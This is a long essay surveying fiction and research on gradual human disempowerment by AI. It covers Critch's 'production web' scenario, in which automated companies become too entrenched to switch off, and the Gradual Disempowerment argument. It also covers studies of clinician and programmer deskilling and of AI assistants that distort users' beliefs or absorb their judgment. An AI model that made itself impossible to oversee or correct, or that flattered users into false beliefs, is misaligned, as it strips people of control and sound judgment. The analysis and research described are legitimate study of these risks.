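Brain's America differs greatly from the future in *Gradual Disempowerment* because a small class of people is still in charge. They own the robots and get what they want from them. Kulveit and colleagues take this danger seriously, but they argue that power could also pass from the owners to the AI systems, because nobody could supervise so much activity at such speed. On their view, the owners in *Manna* would lose power too, only later. They would also distrust Brain's remedy, which makes everyone rich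 through equal shares in the Australia Project. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy to show that wealth may not preserve power. The aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to people who built factories. A resident of Australia who owns one billionth of a system, contributes nothing to it and can't follow its decisions would have little besides legal title to protect that share.

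The blog essay *Before the Machine Stops* reads Forster's story as a parable of AI alignment. Alignment researchers usually worry about whether an AI system will let people correct it, a property they call corrigibility. The essay asks instead whether people will still be able to correct it. The Machine never resists anyone, but nobody knows how to mend it or could live without it, so a system can become indispensable before it has earned any trust and never need to escape. This is an excellent use of the story, but the essay is less convincing when it describes the Machine as optimising for comfort and pursuing that goal too far. Forster's Machine doesn't optimise anything. For example, it makes beds in only one size because a second size would be too much trouble.

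### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes the fullest criticism so far in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that gradual scenarios describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". They include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, bans, new political parties and changes of mood. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventing a machine opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheavals before the AI itself does, and calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

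This description is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask directly whether people would notice and organise, and they discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution. They answer that each of these depends on people being needed, so it loses force as automation spreads. For example, a strike is not much of a threat to an employer who was already about to replace the workers.

But that answer works far better for the end of the process than for the beginning. While a company still needs most of its staff, they can bargain over what it automates, and unions and works councils have already changed how some employers use software that manages workers. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why people would fail to use their leverage while they have it. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. The older fiction contains more resistance than either side mentions.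 The Society for Humanity disobeys Asimov's Machines, and the Ghost Shirts rebel against Vonnegut's machines, but in both cases the machines already run the economy.

A second objection, which also applies to Butler, is that people need not lose control of AI even if they come to depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which classifies the ways AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, makes this point explicitly. It treats human influence as a quantity between 0 and 1 and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By this standard the passengers in *WALL-E* were never permanently disempowered, since a switch on the bridge was enough to restore their influence. The residents of terrafoam probably were, apart from the few whose relatives had bought them shares. *Gradual Disempowerment*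 gives good reasons to expect a loss of influence but explains much less fully why nobody could ever reverse it. Its strongest reason for thinking the loss would be permanent is the automated police.

The claim that institutions look after people only because they need them is also doubtful. Most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway has lived partly on oil money for half a century and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote alongside relatives who do work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its taxpayers. Both replies are reasonable, and neither example tests the central claim directly, because most people were needed in every society on record. But the Norwegian case suggests that institutions people build while they have leverage may last for some time after the leverage has gone.

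A more technical reply is that if each AI system really does what its user wants, millions of people could ask their systems to warn them when they are losing influence and help them do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a civilisation can drift even while each system follows its instructions, much as drivers who all obey their satnavs can still end up in the same traffic jam. Their possible remedies include AI delegates, better forecasting and tools for collective bargaining. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan, but they don't show that these remedies would fail. Much of the disagreement about their paper is about whether good advice makes it easier for people to cooperate or only makes each of them a better competitor.

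### An earring, a web of companies and a chronicle

Scott Alexander's very short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012) is about an earring that advises its wearer. It first whispers that the wearer would be better off removing it, and if the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the warning. It then advises on large decisions, and its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of. It has no purpose of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, even if that is doing a poor job and going home to bed. In time it also advises on breakfast and bedtime, and finally it directs single muscles in a fast private language of hisses and clicks. The wearers become rich and much loved, with large, happy families.

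A visiting sage learns from the priests who prepare the dead for burial that in the brains of the earring's wearers, the parts that reason had withered and the parts that handle reflexes had grown. He puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and has it locked away.

Alexander keeps the small steps, the consent and the comfort of the older stories, and takes deskilling as far as it can go. He leaves out society, so no rival forces anyone to wear the earring and no committee decides anything. His most important change is to leave out the breakdown, which Forster needed. Because the earring never fails, a reader who thinks something has gone wrong can't blame poor maintenance and has to say what these successful, contented people have lost, a question Butler's philosopher answered by appealing to his pride.

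In Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring", the earring's advice is never wrong, and its first advice is to take it off. According to the chronicles, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, but every long-term wearer disobeyed that first advice and none of them seems to have minded. The chroniclers may not have counted it, or the wearer's own mind may have been gone by the time there was something to regret. The story works as well as it does because Alexander doesn't say which. The autopsy makes the question a little too easy, because the withered brains, like the portraits in *WALL-E*, give the audience a physical sign of a loss that the characters can't feel. The question would be harder if the priests had found nothing unusual.

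The "production web" is a story without characters that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, published in several versions in 2021. He and Stuart Russell used it again in a 2023 survey of large-scale risks. In the version that begins with management, companies buy software to advise managers, who soon find that it can run their staff directly. Automated companies can do business fastest with each other, so firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly among themselves, until together they can make everything they need. They replace their remaining human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Eventually everyone realises that the companies are no longer working for human benefit, but by then they are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies do not need farmland, drinking water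 or oxygen, and they use up all three, the oxygen last.

The story opens almost as *Manna* does, with managers replaced first. Critch also keeps Butler's test, since people learn that they can't turn the companies off when they try to and fail. He removes Brain's owners, so nobody benefits in the end, and he makes comfortable dependence lead to fatal dependence instead of treating them as separate. Kulveit and colleagues quote the 2023 version as a match for their own argument. That version also appears as a forecasting scenario in an appendix to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which suggests that stories and predictions have become harder to tell apart.

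In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He places 80 per cent of that probability between 2030 and 2040, which implies a 40 per cent chance for that decade alone. The 50 per cent is a personal judgement, and the story does little to support it. Every step has to happen, from software that manages staff to firms that can defend themselves against armies, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. The story can show that the outcome is possible without a villain, and a reader who doubts the forecast can say which step would fail. The least plausible step may be the long period in which people know what is happening and still own, regulate and supply electricity to the companies.

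Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future" (2025), published online in three parts, is written as a chronicle of the years 2025 to 2040. It follows companies, governments and everyday culture as AI takes over office work and robots then take over physical work. Laine has also written essays arguing that AI that replaces labour will make existing wealth matter more and leave ordinary people with less leverage, and the chronicle is partly an attempt to imagine that world in detail.

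Laine keeps the older stories' slow accumulation of sensible decisions and, like Brain, follows it through an economy rather than a single household or ship. Forster and Pixar begin after the change is complete, when hardly anyone remembers an alternative, but Laine starts in the year of publication, so his readers are the generation that is handing things over. He also has no central character like Vashti. A chronicler can report in one paragraph what happened to wages, elections and friendships, which no single character could see, but a chronicle lacks scenes like the one in which someone drops a book and fails to pick it up. The dates partly make up for this, because readers can check Laine's account of each year as it passes, while readers of "The Machine Stops" can always tell themselves that the breakdown is centuries away.

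## What studies show about the losses the stories describe

Laine's chronicle, like any other story, is not evidence that its ending is likely, because the author chose that ending. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in October 2007. More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated these stories more like history from another planet than like prophecy, and wondered whether that history might repeat itself here.

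One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can give several with a probability for each. He parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. He also calls the future in *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who starts at odds of 1 to 2^100 needs 98 bits to reach 1 to 4, and then only five more to reach 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make that future worth considering, and the film provides none of it. Anyone who asks whether the world will end like "The Machine Stops" has also singled out a future without that evidence.

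But a story can also propose a mechanism, for example that people who rely on a machine get worse at working without it. This is a much smaller claim than a whole future. It doesn't depend on details such as underground rooms, and researchers can test it on people alive now. Yudkowsky's essay leaves room for such tests, since he wants each question argued in its own right. He also warns that films determine which questions people ask. That warning applies here because the four works mostly show machines making people less capable. A fair test also has to allow for people who learn from machines.

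### Colonoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen have raised this share in many trials.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how doctors who use an AI system perform when it is off. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, after which the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, then compared unassisted examinations from the three months before with those from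 the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

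With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations. A hospital that compared this rate only with the rate on days when the AI was off would conclude that the AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, although both rates are lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

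The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 for the 14 men, a difference that could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and the researchers say this may have happened at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

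Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. If so, the doctors lost a habit of attention more than an ability, and they might regain that habit quickly.

A Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study tested this more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

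| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the AI to teach doctors something lasting. It helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjusting for the mix of patients, the researchers found no clear gain or loss afterwards. This is less reassuring for beginners than for experts. Beginners normally improve with time, so ordinary learning during the 17 months or so between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence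 interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations in the same weeks as assisted ones, while the Norwegians did theirs after they had stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the system. That is good news for a hospital that chooses to give up its AI. But when an AI fails suddenly, the doctors have been using it until that moment, so the Polish comparison is closer to the kind of emergency Forster imagined.

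Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline. Those who were already good at it learned faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on doctors' skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. So far, there is some evidence that doctors in the habit of using AI do worse without it, but no evidence that the loss lasts.

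### Programmers who never learned

Vashti never learned to repair the Machine, so experiments on beginners fit her case better than studies of doctors with decades of practice.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

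The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while a typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned a good deal from solving those errors on their own.

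How people used the assistant seems to have mattered greatly. Four participants had it write all the code, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, taking an average of 22 minutes and scoring 65 per cent, almost as high as the group without AI. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or fix their work, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest, at 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

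Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. People paid to do an online task have a reason to take shortcuts, so this doesn't prove they depended on AI.

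In the main study, the AI users could partly tell what they had missed. They reported learning less than the others did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Vashti doesn't suspect that she has missed anything, but she also has nobody to compare herself with.

The experiment lasted about an hour, no participant needed Trio for a job, and no group had help from a human colleague, who might also have done too much of the work. Newer coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks themselves, require even less work from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students using such agents finished tasks without understanding the code. That supports the result for beginners, but only over sessions of about two hours.

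### Advice that people rate highly

People in the stories hand over decisions as well as work. Alexander's earring ends up choosing its wearer's breakfast. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for signs of surrendered judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

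The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. Claude itself rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case might be an assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, or a user who trusts only the assistant's moral guidance.

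Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer still. Anthropic says AI's influence on people's feelings and major decisions is helpful in the vast majority of cases. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

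The risk also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, were told to wait three or four hours before sending them, and came back for the next one. Others asked whether to shower or eat first.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or judgments and showed signs of regret, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Someone who sends the wrong message may find out from the reply, but a person who holds a false belief can't feel that it is false. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that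 nothing has gone wrong, as Forster suggested with Vashti. The comparison is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Training AI on what users like could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented conversations with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it favoured barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

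The figures for severe cases are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still be within one level. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish someone who wanted help with one difficult message from someone who had asked for help with every message for a year, and only the second resembles the wearer of the earring.

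### Months are not generations

None of these studies lasted long enough to test the slow decline the stories describe. If doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by a twentieth each generation, it would drop from 28.4 to about 27.0 per cent in the first. Researchers would need about 15,600 examinations from each generation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. The Polish study had 1,443 unassisted examinations in total.

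*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap", in which records of AI use show people applying skills they already have but not whether newcomers are acquiring any. Collecting more of these records wouldn't close the gap. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper explicitly does not argue that AI has already been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

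People can also lose a skill without their civilisation losing the ability to repair itself. Even if the drop in Poland was real and permanent, the centres had records of what their doctors found, and outsiders could compare them and publish the result. By contrast, Vashti's committee wouldn't even tell her whether anyone else had complained. Testing Forster's larger claim would mean studying institutions, for example by finding out whether a power company still employs anyone who understands the whole network and could restart it by hand.

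### When dependence is harmless

Most people today cannot grow a year's food or make an antibiotic, yet they live longer and more comfortably than people who had to farm to survive. Specialisation normally brings dependence. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues argue that a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without becoming less able to act on his own values.

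Other people still know how to farm and make medicine, which offers some protection, but if machines took over those jobs completely, there might eventually be nobody to ask. Knowledge alone would also not be enough, because modern farmers depend on fuel and fertiliser and could not feed a large city with hand tools, which was Butler's point about steam and population. The risk depends on whether enough people could restore a service before others came to serious harm without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise counts replacement options among the things that can keep delegation reversible.

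Surviving experts are one safeguard, but only if there are enough of them to train successors. Suppose 300 people can run a system without AI, ten of them retire each year, and training a replacement takes eight years. If the country stops training people and starts again only when 80 experts are left, the last of them will retire just as the first new ones qualify. The last safe moment to restart would therefore pass while dozens of experts were still at work and nothing seemed wrong. For this reason, the results on beginners may matter more in the long run than those on experienced doctors.

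A fallback also has to work when the main system doesn't. Doctors can still do an ordinary colonoscopy with the AI switched off, but Forster's Mending Apparatus was part of the Machine it was meant to repair, so it could fail along with it.

Experts also need practice, though the Polish study suggests that practice may not be enough. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the AI caused the decline, doctors need regular days without it, and they also need someone to measure their unassisted results and tell them when they are getting worse.

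These safeguards work for tasks that someone else could do, but less well for judgments about one's own life. A sailor whose GPS fails can ask another sailor for directions, but a man who has let an assistant write his messages in a relationship for a year can't ask an expert what he would have written himself.
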